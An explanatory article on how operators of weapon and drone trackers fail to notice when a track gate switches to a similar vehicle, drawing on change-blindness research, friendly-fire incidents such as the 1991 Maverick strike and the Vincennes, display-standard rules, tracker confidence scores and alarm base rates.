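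The misreading did more damage than a random error would have because it matched what everyone expected. The crew saw vehicles that fitted a description, at a position that fitted a report. Looking harder at the picture would have helped only if something in it had contradicted both the description and the report.

Sixteen days earlier, on 1 February, the same officer's radar warning receiver had indicated that an enemy system was locked onto his helicopter. He saw three vehicles about 3,800 metres away, and by his account they opened fire. But their coordinates were only about 300 metres from an American outpost, and the crews couldn't positively identify them as enemy, so he held fire and the helicopters withdrew. Tests the next day showed that the receiver had identified an American ground radar as an enemy one. On both nights the crews used the vehicles' position to decide what they were,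 and on 1 February they had the position right.

GAO found no evidence that equipment failure caused the deaths or that the navigation systems were working improperly. It named human error as the main cause and added that the commander's fatigue, which the Army's investigation hadn't addressed, may have contributed. The missiles hit the vehicles he had chosen, so a steadier gate or a clearer lock indicator would have confirmed only that the weapon was aimed at them. A map that automatically plotted the designated vehicles and the American line might have exposed the misreading, because he would have seen the vehicles on the wrong side of the line without reading a coordinate.

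## Do operators notice when the track moves to another object?

An operator may designate the right van, check it in a clear picture and still attack the van beside it, because the tracker can switch to that van after the check. The gate still moves smoothly and the display still shows lock, so the only change is in which van is inside the gate.

In their Air Force patent, Stanard and colleagues complain that existing trackers don't alert users when they fail, so users find out only when the box moves off the target or disappears. When the track switches to another vehicle, the box moves off the target but settles on that vehicle.

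The patent also describes how much Air Force crews worry about losing a vehicle. A sign on the wall of one drone operations centre counted the days since a crew had last lost one during a mission. Analysts take turns watching the video without a break, usually for 30 or 60 minutes, and several people may watch the same video during a strike. Some observers trace the vehicle on the screen with a finger or a pencil, which helps against track switches in particular because tracing doesn't depend on the gate.

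### Jumps, drifts and switches out of sight

What the operator sees depends on how the tracker gets from one vehicle to the other.

| Kind of switch | What the gate does | Possible clue | Why an operator may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Leaves one vehicle and appears on another within a frame or two | The sudden movement | A blink, a glance away or a break in the video |
| Slow drift | Slides across while two vehicles overlap or pass | For a few seconds, the gate covers parts of both | The gate never moves suddenly |
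| Switch behind an obstacle | Reaches the obstacle with one vehicle and leaves it with another | A different speed, lane or load | The vehicles were out of sight at the time |

Suppose a fixed camera's picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 100 metres of road, and two vans are driving along it with their centres 15 metres apart. If the gate jumps from one van to the other, it moves 192 pixels in a single frame, which someone watching the gate should notice. A drift is much harder to notice. If the other van overtakes the designated one at a relative speed of 2 metres per second and the gate follows it, the gate moves off the designated van at about 26 pixels per second, which is less than one pixel per frame at 30 frames per second.

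If the camera turns to follow the tracked object, as the Javelin's seeker does, the gate ends up where it started, and the road and both vans slide sideways by 192 pixels instead. An operator may mistake this for an ordinary camera movement. If the operator has zoomed in until the picture covers only 20 metres, the designated van leaves the screen, and the operator can no longer compare the two vans.

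Rodriguez, Jantzi and Smith, in *Change blindness*, compared sudden and gradual movements on a US Army map display that shows military units as icons. Some icons moved 17.5 millimetres at once, and others covered the same distance in ten steps of 1.75 millimetres. People noticed the sudden moves no more often than the gradual ones, but responded faster to those they did notice. This suggests that operators would take longer to notice a track gate drifting to another object than one jumping to it, and that they could miss a jump too. The comparison is loose, though, because any movement of an icon was a change to be noticed, whereas a gate on a moving vehicle is supposed to move.

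If the track switches to another van while the target is behind an obstacle, the operator can't see the switch happen. The operator has to remember what the original van looked like and where it should come out, then compare that with the van now in the gate, which people do poorly.

### Change blindness on military displays

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change, typically because something masks the moment it happens. A change normally causes a flicker or movement that draws the eye, but if a blink or flash hides that signal, people have to rely on memory. Simons and Ambinder (2005), in *Change Blindness*, review the research and conclude that people are aware of far less of their surroundings than they intuitively believe. An operator may therefore confidently expect to notice the track moving to another object and still miss it.

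In *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004) tested whether people notice changes on a display during tasks like those of naval command staff, who search displays, assess the situation and talk on the radio at the same time. The display had eight objects of interest, and participants had to identify the one that had changed. On nearly a third of the trials, they needed two or more selections to find it. On 15% of the trials, they chose wrongly three times and then did no better than chance, which was 20% with five objects left.

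These participants were asked to look for a changed object, but an operator gets no such request when the track switches and so has to suspect a change before looking for one.

Having fewer objects on the screen doesn't solve the problem. In *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, Durlach and Chen (2003) used the same type of Army map display as Rodriguez and colleagues, with at most two icons. One marked the user's own position and never changed. Eighteen students watched for changes to the other icon and to a count of urgent messages, and clicked on a bar whenever they saw a change.

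The students noticed every time an icon appeared or disappeared, nearly every change of colour, and about 90% of the changes of position. Of these, small movements near the edge of the map were the hardest to see, and the students missed more than a quarter of them. They did worst when the symbol inside the icon changed from one type of vehicle to another.

| Change of vehicle symbol | Noticed | Average time to report it |
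|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle and reconnaissance | 87.6% | 2.4 seconds |
| Bradley and reconnaissance | 85.9% | 2.4 seconds |
| Wheeled vehicle and Bradley | 53.4% | 3.5 seconds |

The reconnaissance symbol is simple and the other two are more complex, so a change between the two complex symbols is harder to see. On a weapon display, losing the target makes a symbol appear or disappear, a kind of change the students never missed. A track switch puts a similar vehicle inside the same box, and the students missed almost half of the symbol swaps that were most like that. The percentages don't carry over to video, because the icons were only about 6 millimetres wide and real vehicles have more distinguishing features.

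The students sometimes also had to do another task on the same computer, such as sending a message or setting a reminder. They noticed only about half of the icon changes that happened during one of these tasks or just as its last window closed. Durlach and Chen compared eleven of these changes with identical ones that happened without an extra task. In all eleven comparisons, people noticed the change no more often when they were busy. The effect is clear, but its exact size is uncertain because only eight or nine people saw each change.

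A change is also harder to notice when others happen at the same time. *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display* describes another experiment with a military map, in which people noticed a change 79.6% of the time when it happened alone and 69.3% of the time when it happened with two others. They noticed all three changes only 37% of the time. An operator faces a similar problem when a group of vehicles comes out from behind trees, because every vehicle has changed position and the track's switch to another vehicle is only one more change.

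Trackers also tend to fail at moments when people are likely to miss a change. According to Stanard and colleagues, switching between colour and infrared, changing magnification, swinging the camera quickly, and blur or gaps in the video can all disrupt a tracker. Durlach and Chen list blinks, screen flashes and a shift of the scene among the events that hide changes from people. Switching to infrared changes the whole picture at once. If the tracker moves to the neighbouring van at that moment, the gate changes position while everything else on the screen looks different too.

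### Looking at the change and missing it

*Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) used an eye tracker to test whether people miss only what they haven't looked at. If they did, training could teach operators to keep their eyes on the gate. Fifty-one students acted as radar operators on a Canadian frigate. They classified up to ten aircraft at a time by threat, fired missiles at hostile ones, and had to react when an aircraft that had seemed harmless or uncertain became hostile. Each student faced 128 of these changes in about an hour.

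Students with the ordinary display missed 13.2% of the critical changes, or about 17 each. A second group, who had a table that listed every change, missed 14.9%, which was not a significant difference. Every critical change came with a change in the aircraft's speed or direction that was visible on the radar.

The students looked at almost 90% of the aircraft within 15 seconds of the change. They hadn't looked at most of the changes they missed, but they had looked directly at some of them. With the ordinary display, they spent an average of 0.67 seconds looking at an aircraft whose change they missed and 1.67 seconds at one whose change they caught. Part of this difference is because people who notice a change have to keep looking at the aircraft to deal with it.

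Vallières and colleagues counted a change as missed if the student did nothing about the aircraft within 15 seconds. This would include changes that a student noticed but was too busy with another aircraft to act on, so the figure may be somewhat too high. This matters less for a weapon operator, since noticing a switch without acting on it does not stop the weapon.

### Following a position and losing the identity

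Change blindness explains why people miss a switch when something interrupts their view. Experiments on tracking several objects at once show that people can also lose track of which object is which while they are watching them.

In the standard version of these experiments, a few of the identical discs on a screen blink to mark them as targets. All the discs then move around for several seconds, after which the viewer points out the targets. People can usually follow about four. In Pylyshyn's *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004), each target also had an identity at the start, such as a number or the corner it started from. People who had followed the targets were poor at recalling which was which.

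*Multiple object tracking without pre-attentive indexing* (2024) describes how one of Pylyshyn's experiments separated the ability to track targets from the ability to remember which target was which. Participants picked out all the targets and then gave each its label. Someone who picked out all four but swapped two labels would have tracked perfectly but identified only half the targets correctly. According to Pylyshyn, people tended to lose identities when objects came close together, and they confused two targets with each other more often than they confused a target with a non-target.

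Identical discs may be an unfair test, since nothing about them reminds the viewer which is which, so *Tracking unique objects* (Horowitz, Klieger and colleagues, 2007) used cartoon animals that were easy to tell apart and name. Eight animals, four of them targets, moved among 20 cartoon cactuses. After at least 13 seconds in most of the experiments, all the animals went behind cactuses. The viewer then had to click on the hiding places of all the targets or of one particular animal, such as the zebra.

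Guessing is easier in one task than in the other, so Horowitz and colleagues converted both scores into the number of animals a person had really followed. For the question about one animal, they used this formula:

p = k/t + (1 − k/t) × 1/(a − k)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, k is the number of animals the person has tracked, t is the number of targets and a is the number of cactuses. The first part is the chance that the question is about an animal the person has tracked. The second part covers a lucky guess among the cactuses the person can't rule out.

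In the first experiment, the eight participants tracked an average of 2.9 animals when they only had to point out the targets, but 1.6 when they had to find a particular one, such as the zebra. With four targets and 20 cactuses, someone who tracked 1.6 animals would find the zebra about 43% of the time. Across several experiments, the averages ranged from 2.3 to 3.4 for positions and from 1.4 to 2.6 for identities.

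Jiang, Matuk and colleagues (2026) keep these estimates in *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, putting the limit at three or four objects when people follow them as a set and at one or two when each object's identity matters. The two tasks also compete, so when people concentrate on positions, they get worse at tracking identities, even if the identities stay visible until the test.

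Eye movements suggest a reason. Hyönä, Li and Oksama (2019) reviewed eye-tracking studies in *Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking* and found that people following identical objects often look at the empty space between them. When the objects have separate identities, people keep moving their eyes from one target to the next, presumably to refresh their memory of which is where. An operator who looks away from the vehicles, for example to read a map, stops refreshing that memory.

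A track gate follows a position, which is the easier part of tracking a target. The operator still has the harder task of remembering which of several similar vehicles is at that position. The gate may make this harder because it already shows the operator where the target is supposed to be.

### When software does the following

No public experiment has tested whether operators notice a track switch on a weapon's lock display. The closest is a 1990s experiment with a ship's sensor display.

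In *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability*, McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula (1998) asked people to track vessels around their own ship. At regular intervals, the computer listed a new set of signals, and participants had to match each signal to a known vessel, treat it as a new vessel or reject it as noise. They could do this themselves or hand vessels over to an automatic tracker.

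The tracker searched for signals near each vessel's last known position and selected the most likely one. McFadden and colleagues explain that no such tracker can be perfect, because it loses vessels that are fast or turn unexpectedly if it searches a small area, but a larger area may lead to a track switch, in which it picks a signal from another vessel.

The display put an X in a vessel's marker if the tracker found no match for the vessel, but if the tracker matched the vessel to the wrong signal, the marker looked the same as after a correct match. Participants were supposed to check the tracker's matches and correct any that were wrong.

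When the tracker was reliable, some participants failed to recognise its errors, even though they received feedback and had enough time to correct them. Participants also used the tracker more as it became more reliable. In the second experiment, most participants who did the harder version of the task continuously handed vessels over to the tracker, however reliable it was. A tracker that rarely switches to another object therefore leads to fewer errors overall, but people may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

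The task differed from guiding a weapon. Participants had to look after several vessels, shown as symbols instead of video, on a display that changed in steps. They also could not recognise a vessel by its appearance, the way an operator can recognise a distinctive truck in a good picture.

People can be very good at following an object in video by eye. *Global Instance Tracking* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compared people with tracking software on long videos in which the target could disappear and come back. The collection has 500 videos averaging about eight minutes each. The researchers compared where people looked with the boxes the software drew. The software did well when the target moved smoothly, but failed when the target was hidden or moving fast, or when the light was poor. People stayed fast and accurate in these conditions.

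Trackers have had four years to improve since then, so the gap may be smaller now. The result for people is still encouraging, but it applies to people who follow the target themselves. An operator who does this will see the gate move off the van when the tracker switches. If the operator instead looks for the gate first and assumes the van is inside it, they are no longer comparing the two and can miss the switch.

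Outside observers judging a tracker's output may not give switches much weight either. In *Tracking the Trackers*, Leal-Taixé, Milan and colleagues (2017) analysed software that follows every pedestrian in a street scene and gives each a number. On the more crowded of two sets of videos, the 16 trackers each made between 359 and 3,108 identity switches. The researchers also asked people to assess tracking results, to find out which of the usual scores best matched human judgement.

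The score that agreed best with the observers' judgements adds up missed pedestrians, false detections and identity switches. For the tracker at the top of the table, switches made up only about 0.4% of these errors, so leaving them out would hardly have changed the score. This doesn't prove that the observers overlooked switches, because there were far more missed pedestrians to notice. But viewers can easily overlook a switch when the only sign of it is a change in a box's colour or number, and a display with a single gate doesn't give them even that sign.

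### Is one target easier to watch than many?

An operator guiding a weapon usually watches one vehicle, while most of these experiments gave people several things to follow, so the operator should do better. Some of the evidence supports this. In the experiments of Horowitz and colleagues, even the lowest average for identities was 1.4 animals, which is more than the single target an operator has to follow. Pylyshyn found that people mostly confused targets with each other, which can't happen when there is only one. A real vehicle also has more recognisable features than an icon or a disc, and an operator who knows the consequences of a mistake has more reason to pay attention than a student in a laboratory.

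But the students in Durlach and Chen's experiment had only one icon that could change, and they still missed almost half of the changes between similar vehicles. They missed about half of all changes that came during or just after another task. An operator who talks to a commander, checks a map or flies the drone spends much of a mission doing another task or just finishing one. Stanard and colleagues present it as a main benefit of automatic tracking that the person steering the camera can attend to other things instead of watching constantly. The more the tracker frees operators to do this, the less they behave like someone watching a single target.

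Expectation also affects whether people notice a change. Participants in the map experiments knew that changes were coming and saw many of them within an hour, but a track switch may be so rare that an operator never sees one in training. *Enhancing change detection of the unexpected in monitoring tasks*, a study of military surveillance, describes unexpected events as particularly difficult to detect. It discusses both change blindness and inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere. An operator who is judging when to attack could fail to notice that the van no longer has a roof rack.

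An operator who keeps both vans in view and does nothing else will probably notice most jumps between them. Noticing is less likely if the gate drifts slowly, the vans look alike or the operator has just been busy with something else. It is least likely when the switch happens behind an obstacle and no visible feature distinguishes the vans, because then even perfect attention isn't enough. None of the experiments gives a percentage that one could apply to a weapon display.

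### The Maverick that hit a Marine vehicle

On the night of 29–30 January 1991, a US Air Force A-10 attack aircraft was supporting US Marines fighting Iraqi forces near the Kuwaiti border. It launched an infrared Maverick missile that destroyed one of the Marines' own light armoured vehicles, killing seven Marines. According to *U.S. Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991*, a Marine air controller on the ground was directing the aircraft. An investigation determined that the vehicle was about 6,000 metres from the pilot's intended target.

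The Marine Corps history doesn't explain how the missile ended up there. Proposed explanations have included a faulty missile and a lock on the wrong vehicle, and it's also conceivable that the track switched after launch. The pilot would have seen something different in each case.

| Possible cause | In the gate before launch | What went wrong | Could the display have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
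| Lock on the wrong vehicle | The Marine vehicle | The pilot's choice of target | Only if the pilot could recognise the vehicle or its position |
| Track switch in flight | The intended target | The seeker moved to another source of heat | No |
| Faulty missile | The intended target | The missile's steering or seeker | Not if the fault appeared after launch |

In all three cases, the pilot would have seen a normal lock before launch. A Maverick pilot, like a Javelin gunner, sees the seeker's picture only until launch, so no symbol could have shown a later fault or switch to another object.

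The distance makes an ordinary switch between neighbouring vehicles unlikely. If the aircraft was 10 kilometres from its target and the Marine vehicle was 6 kilometres to one side of the target, the two vehicles were about 31 degrees apart. Even a 10-degree field of view covers only about 1,750 metres at that distance, so the seeker couldn't have had both in view. They would have appeared closer together if one was behind the other. From a height of 500 metres, vehicles 4 and 10 kilometres away along the same line are only about 4 degrees apart. A seeker could then find the nearer vehicle on its way to the farther one, but the history doesn't give the aircraft's height or direction.

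A fault alone also doesn't fully explain the hit, because a missile that simply fell would be much more likely to land in empty desert than on a vehicle. If the missile failed, either the Marines were very unlucky or its seeker picked up the heat of their vehicle after losing the intended target.

If the pilot had locked onto the wrong vehicle, the gate would have surrounded a warm armoured vehicle in a heat picture that might have been too coarse to identify it. The position would have been the better clue, but an error of 6,000 metres, though easy to see on a map, can't be seen on a display that shows only a few hundred metres of desert around the gate.

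The commanders responded by putting a Marine liaison officer, who was also a qualified air controller, on board each aircraft that assigned targets, and giving these officers control over air attacks in four areas along the front. This could help prevent a pilot from attacking in the wrong place, but not a track switch or a missile fault. The change isn't evidence of what the commanders thought had happened on 29–30 January, because they were also responding to an attack six days earlier. An airborne command centre had cleared two A-10s to attack a convoy in Kuwait, but the aircraft fired on Marine reconnaissance vehicles south of the border.

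About an hour before the Maverick hit, a Marine unit nearby fired a TOW missile that struck another Marine vehicle and killed four people. If the gunner was aiming at that vehicle, even the TOW's continuous view of the target was not enough to reveal the mistake.

### The Vincennes and the track number

A label changed in the USS Vincennes incident, although people sometimes cite it as a case of a weapon system confusing two targets. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

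Warships that share radar data give every aircraft a track number so that people on different ships can refer to the same one. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, but another American ship, the USS Sides, had given it 4131. The system matched both numbers to one aircraft and kept 4131. It later reused 4474 for an American military aircraft that was descending a long way from the Vincennes.

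Some of the crew still knew the airliner as 4474. When the captain asked what 4474 was doing, anyone who entered that number would have seen the other aircraft's data. This may explain why crew members reported that the approaching aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might, when the ship's recordings showed that the airliner was climbing.

It is unclear how much the number contributed to the false reports. The Navy's investigation attributed them mainly to stress and to crew members unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. The number could also have contributed, since someone who expects an attack has little reason to question a reading that seems to confirm it.

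On the Vincennes, the radar kept following the airliner, and the missiles hit the aircraft that the crew had chosen to engage, but the airliner's track number, 4474, moved to a different aircraft. This was different from a track switch in a seeker, in which the tracker moves to a different object while the operator's name for the target stays the same. An operator may notice a track switch by looking more closely at the track gate, but examining the radar track of 4474 more closely would only have given the crew more accurate information about the wrong aircraft.

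Drone displays could reproduce the Vincennes problem if their software numbers the objects it detects. Suppose a commander approves an attack on "number 4", the truck with that number drives under a bridge, and the software gives the number to the next truck it finds. A pilot who then clicks on number 4 follows the order exactly, but the tracker locks onto the new truck. Because the tracker stays on that truck, there is no switch for anyone to notice.

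## How should a display show that a track is weakening or lost?

People miss many changes on a screen, so a display should draw attention to the moments when a track is most likely to go wrong. An on/off lock indicator can't do this, because a track can be in at least five conditions, each requiring a different response.

| Condition | What the tracker has | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Good track | A clear match | Check from time to time that the gate is on the right object |
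| Weak track | A poor match, with the object still in view | Look now, while there is still something to compare |
| Coasting | A prediction, but no view of the object | Watch the place where the object should come out |
| Lost | Nothing to follow | Find the object and designate it again |
| Reacquired without the operator | A clear match after a gap | Check that it is the same object |

A reacquired track may look just like one that was never lost, so the display has to keep showing that the track was lost. A "reacquired" mark could stay on the gate until the operator has checked the object.

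Weak tracking and coasting also need separate cues, because looking at the gate helps the operator when the match is poor, but a coasting gate may contain only background, such as leaves. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors standard, makes a similar distinction by requiring automated systems to inform the user of both failure and degradation.

While the tracker coasts, the display could also show how uncertain the target's predicted position is. Suppose the designated van drives at 10 metres per second behind a row of trees, with a similar van 15 metres behind it. If the designated van brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it will be 6 metres short of its predicted position after 2 seconds and 15 metres short after about 3.2 seconds. It could then be at the second van's predicted position. A gate that grew with this uncertainty would show the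 operator when position alone could no longer distinguish the two vans.

### Choosing a cue

| Cue | Noticeable when the operator looks elsewhere | Colour blindness | Bright sunlight | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing | Sometimes, if it is near the centre of view | No effect | Harder to see | Lost or reacquired |
| Colour | Poorly | Red, amber and green may look alike | Washes out | Reinforcing another cue |
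| Line style | No | No effect | Fine gaps disappear | Coasting |
| Words | No | No effect | Need size and contrast | Naming the condition |
| Sound | Yes, unless noise masks it | No effect | No effect | Lost |
| Vibration | Yes, if a hand is on the control | No effect | No effect | Lost, in noisy places |

People typically react to an expected sound or touch in about 0.15 seconds and to a light in about 0.2 seconds. This difference matters less than where the operator is looking. If a gate turns red at a random moment during a four-second look at a map, the operator will see the change two seconds late on average. A sound reaches operators at once wherever they are looking, but radio calls and engine noise can drown it out. Vibration has the same advantage, but a moving vehicle can mask it, and it conveys little more than that something has happened.

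A flashing gate can mislead someone who glances at it. At 0.8 flashes per second, with equal times on and off, the gate stays visible for 0.625 seconds at a time. About a quarter of glances lasting 0.3 seconds would fall entirely within a visible period, so the gate would look solid. At two flashes per second, the gate would turn on or off during every such glance.

Colour is a familiar cue, but it is easily lost. About one man in 12 of northern European descent has some form of red-green colour blindness. Sunlight also reduces contrast. In 50,000 lux, a screen that scatters back 2% of the light adds about 320 candelas per square metre to everything on it. A symbol of 300 candelas per square metre on a background of 100 is three times as bright as its surroundings indoors, but only about 1.5 times as bright in that sunlight.

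Dashed lines work without colour and suit coasting, since the broken outline suggests that the tracker has no view of the object. But each side of a gate 12 pixels wide has room for only two 4-pixel dashes and one gap, so a word or marker beside the gate is easier to see for small targets.

### What MIL-STD-1472 requires

*MIL-STD-1472 Revision H* (2020) is the US military's general standard for designing equipment around its users. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022), an assessment of a design toolkit for space software, reproduces the standard's section on information systems. Several rules in that section affect how a display can show the state of a track.

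| Rule | Consequence for a track display |
|---|---|
| At most two flash rates, between 0.8 and 5 per second and at least 2 per second apart; the faster one for more critical information | A reacquired track could flash at 1.5 per second and a lost one at 4 |
| Text that people must read must not flash | A symbol beside the word LOST can flash instead |
| Colour must not serve to attract attention outside the best area of vision | A distant red border needs a sound or another cue as well |
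| Colour must not be the only code where protective eyewear filters out some colours | Each colour needs a matching shape or word |
| Colour-filled symbols must replace outlined ones, to make them easier to detect | A small marker can be filled, but a filled gate would cover the target |
| Small symbols should be at least 5.8 milliradians high where accurate colour perception matters | At 60 centimetres from the eye, this is about 3.5 millimetres |
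| Sounds must supplement visual signals and direct the user to the right display | A chime alone is not enough |
| Values that people must read reliably must not change more than once per second | A score that the tracker computes 30 times a second needs smoothing |

The standard also requires error messages to appear within 0.2 seconds of the system detecting an error. That limit doesn't help if the tracker never detects the error, as with most track switches.

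None of these rules prescribes a symbol for a weak, coasting or reacquired track, so two displays could follow all of them and still use opposite cues. Brackets can also be ambiguous. *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a standard for army air-defence displays, uses brackets, a box or reversed brightness to show that the operator has selected a symbol, while solid brackets on a Javelin show that the seeker has a lock. Someone who knows both displays could mistake an operator's selection for a seeker lock, or the reverse.

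The air-defence standard reserves the faster blink rate for tracks that need urgent attention, such as those with a conflict over identity, and allows only one symbol at a time to blink at that rate. A drone display could also blink a reacquired target at the faster rate, because the tracker has a position but the operator has a new reason to doubt the target's identity.

### What a confidence score measures

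A display can show a weak track only if the tracker can measure weakness. The simplest historical example is a correlation tracker, which compares a template made from the designated object with every position in a search area. The result is a map of numbers with a peak where the match is best. The peak-to-sidelobe ratio measures how clearly that peak stands out:

PSR = (peak − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the map outside a small area around the peak. In a tracker that David Bolme and colleagues described in 2010, the ratio was usually between 20 and 60 during normal tracking. A fall to about 7 indicated that the object was hidden or that tracking had failed.

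Suppose μ is 0.05 and σ is 0.025 while two similar vans pass behind a tree.

| What the tracker can see | Peak | PSR |
|---|---|---|
| The designated van | 0.80 | 30 |
| The tree | 0.22 | 6.8 |
| Only the other van, coming out | 0.75 | 28 |

The score correctly falls when the van is lost behind the tree, but then rises almost to its old value on the wrong van, because it measures resemblance to the template and the two vans look much alike. When both vans are in view, the second one creates another peak, which increases σ and lowers the ratio. The score can therefore dip while both are visible and recover when only one is left, even if it is the wrong one.

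Updating the template makes the error harder to detect. Bolme's tracker gave each new frame a weight of 12.5% so it could follow gradual changes in the object's appearance. At 30 frames per second, about 98% of the template would come from the other van one second after a switch, so the tracker would mostly be comparing that van with itself.

The Air Force design by Stanard and colleagues combines three methods of finding a vehicle: by its appearance, by its motion and by a prediction from its earlier path. They define confidence as the likelihood that the tracked object is the designated one, but their formulas measure only how much the vehicle's appearance has changed and how the size of the moving patch compares with a reference. The design uses these scores to choose the method and the gate's colour.

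| Appearance score | Motion score | Source of the position | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Any | Appearance | Green |
| Below 80% | 50% or more | Motion | Yellow |
| Below 80% | 26–49% | Prediction | Red |
| Below 80% | 25% or less | None; tracking stops | None |

A neighbouring van could pass either of the first two tests. It may look similar enough to score 80% on appearance. If it doesn't, the motion method counts anything moving near the object's last position as part of the object, and another van of the same size would fit the reference well. Stanard and colleagues acknowledge that confidence may stay relatively high when the tracker moves to a different vehicle.

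The number on this display can also seem to contradict the gate's colour, because the number is the highest of the methods' scores, while the colour depends on which method supplies the position. For example, appearance and motion scores of 75% and 95% would produce "95%" and a yellow gate, while scores of 82% and 60% would produce "82%" and a green one.

### When a score of 90% means 90%

Most current trackers use neural networks to compare learned features instead of raw brightness. They usually work better when the angle or light changes, and many produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. The score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated. If a calibrated tracker gives 1,000 frames a score of 0.9, the right object is in the gate in about 900 of them. A tracker that is right in only 780 of them is overconfident by 12 percentage points.

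Even perfect calibration on average may not help an operator. Suppose a tracker gives all 1,000 frames a score of 0.9. It is always right in the 900 frames where a single vehicle is on the road, and always wrong in the other 100, where it has switched to a similar vehicle. The score is perfectly calibrated over the whole set but gives no sign of the switch. Testers therefore need to check calibration separately for scenes with similar objects and for the period after an object has been hidden.

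SAM 2, a model that outlines objects in video, proposes several possible outlines in each frame. In a 2025 paper, Jovana Videnovic, Alan Lukežič and Matej Kristan added a memory for distractors, which are objects that resemble the target. Their method uses disagreement between the chosen outline and the alternatives to recognise a confusing scene, and stores examples that help it tell the target from the distractor later.

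This improved tracking, and the same disagreement could give a better warning than the score of the best match. A display could show "two possible targets" while both vans are in view, before the tracker makes an error. The warning would work less well when the vans pass behind a tree, because the wrong van may be the only candidate when it comes out.

### Does showing confidence help people?

The best-known experiment had an encouraging result, though it tested a different task. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw its confidence change during the flight.

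The pilots who saw updates to the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they were better at judging how accurate the aid was. According to slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, the display showed both current confidence and its history. That history could also help a weapon operator, because a brief drop in confidence when a target passed behind a tree is a reason to check the track even if it now looks strong.

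The icing aid's confidence was about the problem the pilots were trying to solve, but a tracker's score measures only how closely the object it is following resembles the target. If the tracker switches to a similar-looking object, an operator who trusts it exactly as much as the score warrants will still be wrong.

In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested four ways to display the varying reliability of a simulated combat aid that identified targets. The displays showed reliability as either a pie chart or a random mesh, and either combined it with the target's identity or showed the two separately. Participants engaged targets in a simulation in the first experiment and briefly viewed still scenes from it in the second.

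People relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both identity and reliability. They also distinguished targets better with the mesh than with the pie chart, although in the second experiment they did so only at lower levels of reliability. This result supports putting a track display's warning on or beside the gate instead of in a corner of the screen. It doesn't show that people would notice a switch, because they were given the aid's reliability.

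Experiments with other kinds of likelihood information have had mixed results, possibly in part because people have to keep adjusting their trust. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, emphasise the need to recalibrate trust when a system's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other information. A tracker's performance can fluctuate within seconds, which leaves an operator little time to learn how much to trust a score.

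### The case against more indicators

Each new indicator draws the operator's attention away from the target. The prototype by Stanard and colleagues shows confidence through a strip above the video, the colour of the gate and a coloured trail behind the vehicle. When confidence is low, it adds a red border and a repeated alarm. An operator who misses one cue can still notice another, but the cues mostly show the same score. If the tracker switches to another object and that score stays high, all the indicators will suggest that the track is still good.

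Precise-looking cues can also be too persuasive. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 people search for an object among 48 in a room, with or without cues in an augmented-reality headset. The cues were occasionally wrong. As the title suggests, help that speeds up a search can also lead people to accept a mistake. A figure such as "95%" on a track gate carries a similar risk, especially if the operator reads it as the probability that the seeker has the right target.

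To find out whether an indicator helps, testers would have to count the wrong tracks that operators catch and miss with and without it. Asking operators whether they like the display isn't enough. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* found that search conditions strongly affected how reliable an aid had to be before it improved performance. Those conditions had less effect on people's reported trust and workload, which suggests that they may not have noticed how their own performance was changing.

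One compromise is to show an extra cue only when the track becomes less certain. In a 2020 study described in the NDIA slides, Okamura and Yamada presented cues only when a person's trust appeared to need correction. Every type of cue they tried improved trust calibration compared with no cue. A tracker might similarly show an ordinary gate during a good track and add a mark after a gap or when a second candidate appears. This adds little clutter, but an operator may treat the absence of a mark as proof that the track is good.

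Delaying a warning to reduce false alarms can also leave operators unaware of a real tracking error. In the Air Force prototype, the low-confidence alarm starts only after confidence has been low for at least one second. If confidence dipped for half a second while the tracker moved between two similar vans, the alarm would not start.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose track switches occur in 2% of engagements, and an alarm detects 90% of them but also sounds in 5% of engagements without a switch. In 10,000 engagements, the alarm would detect 180 of the 200 switches and sound falsely in 490 of the other 9,800 engagements. Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27%, would be true.

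The result depends heavily on how common switches are and how the designer sets the alarm.

| Engagements with a switch | Switches caught | False alarms in engagements without one | True alarms | Switches missed per 10,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 8% | 5 |
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% | 20 |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% | 20 |
| 2% | 70% | 1% | 59% | 60 |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% | 200 |

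An alarm that is wrong almost three times out of four may still be worth having, because a false alarm only requires a second look, while a missed switch can lead the weapon to destroy the wrong vehicle. But this assumes that operators keep taking that second look. If they ignore half of the alarms, they check only 90 of the 200 switches, and they must still recognise the wrong vehicle each time.

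In this example, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. When no alarm sounds, the chance that the track has switched vehicles falls from 2% to about 0.2%. But the 20 missed switches are likely to include the hardest cases, where the track moves smoothly between two nearly identical vehicles, and these are also the cases an operator is most likely to miss.

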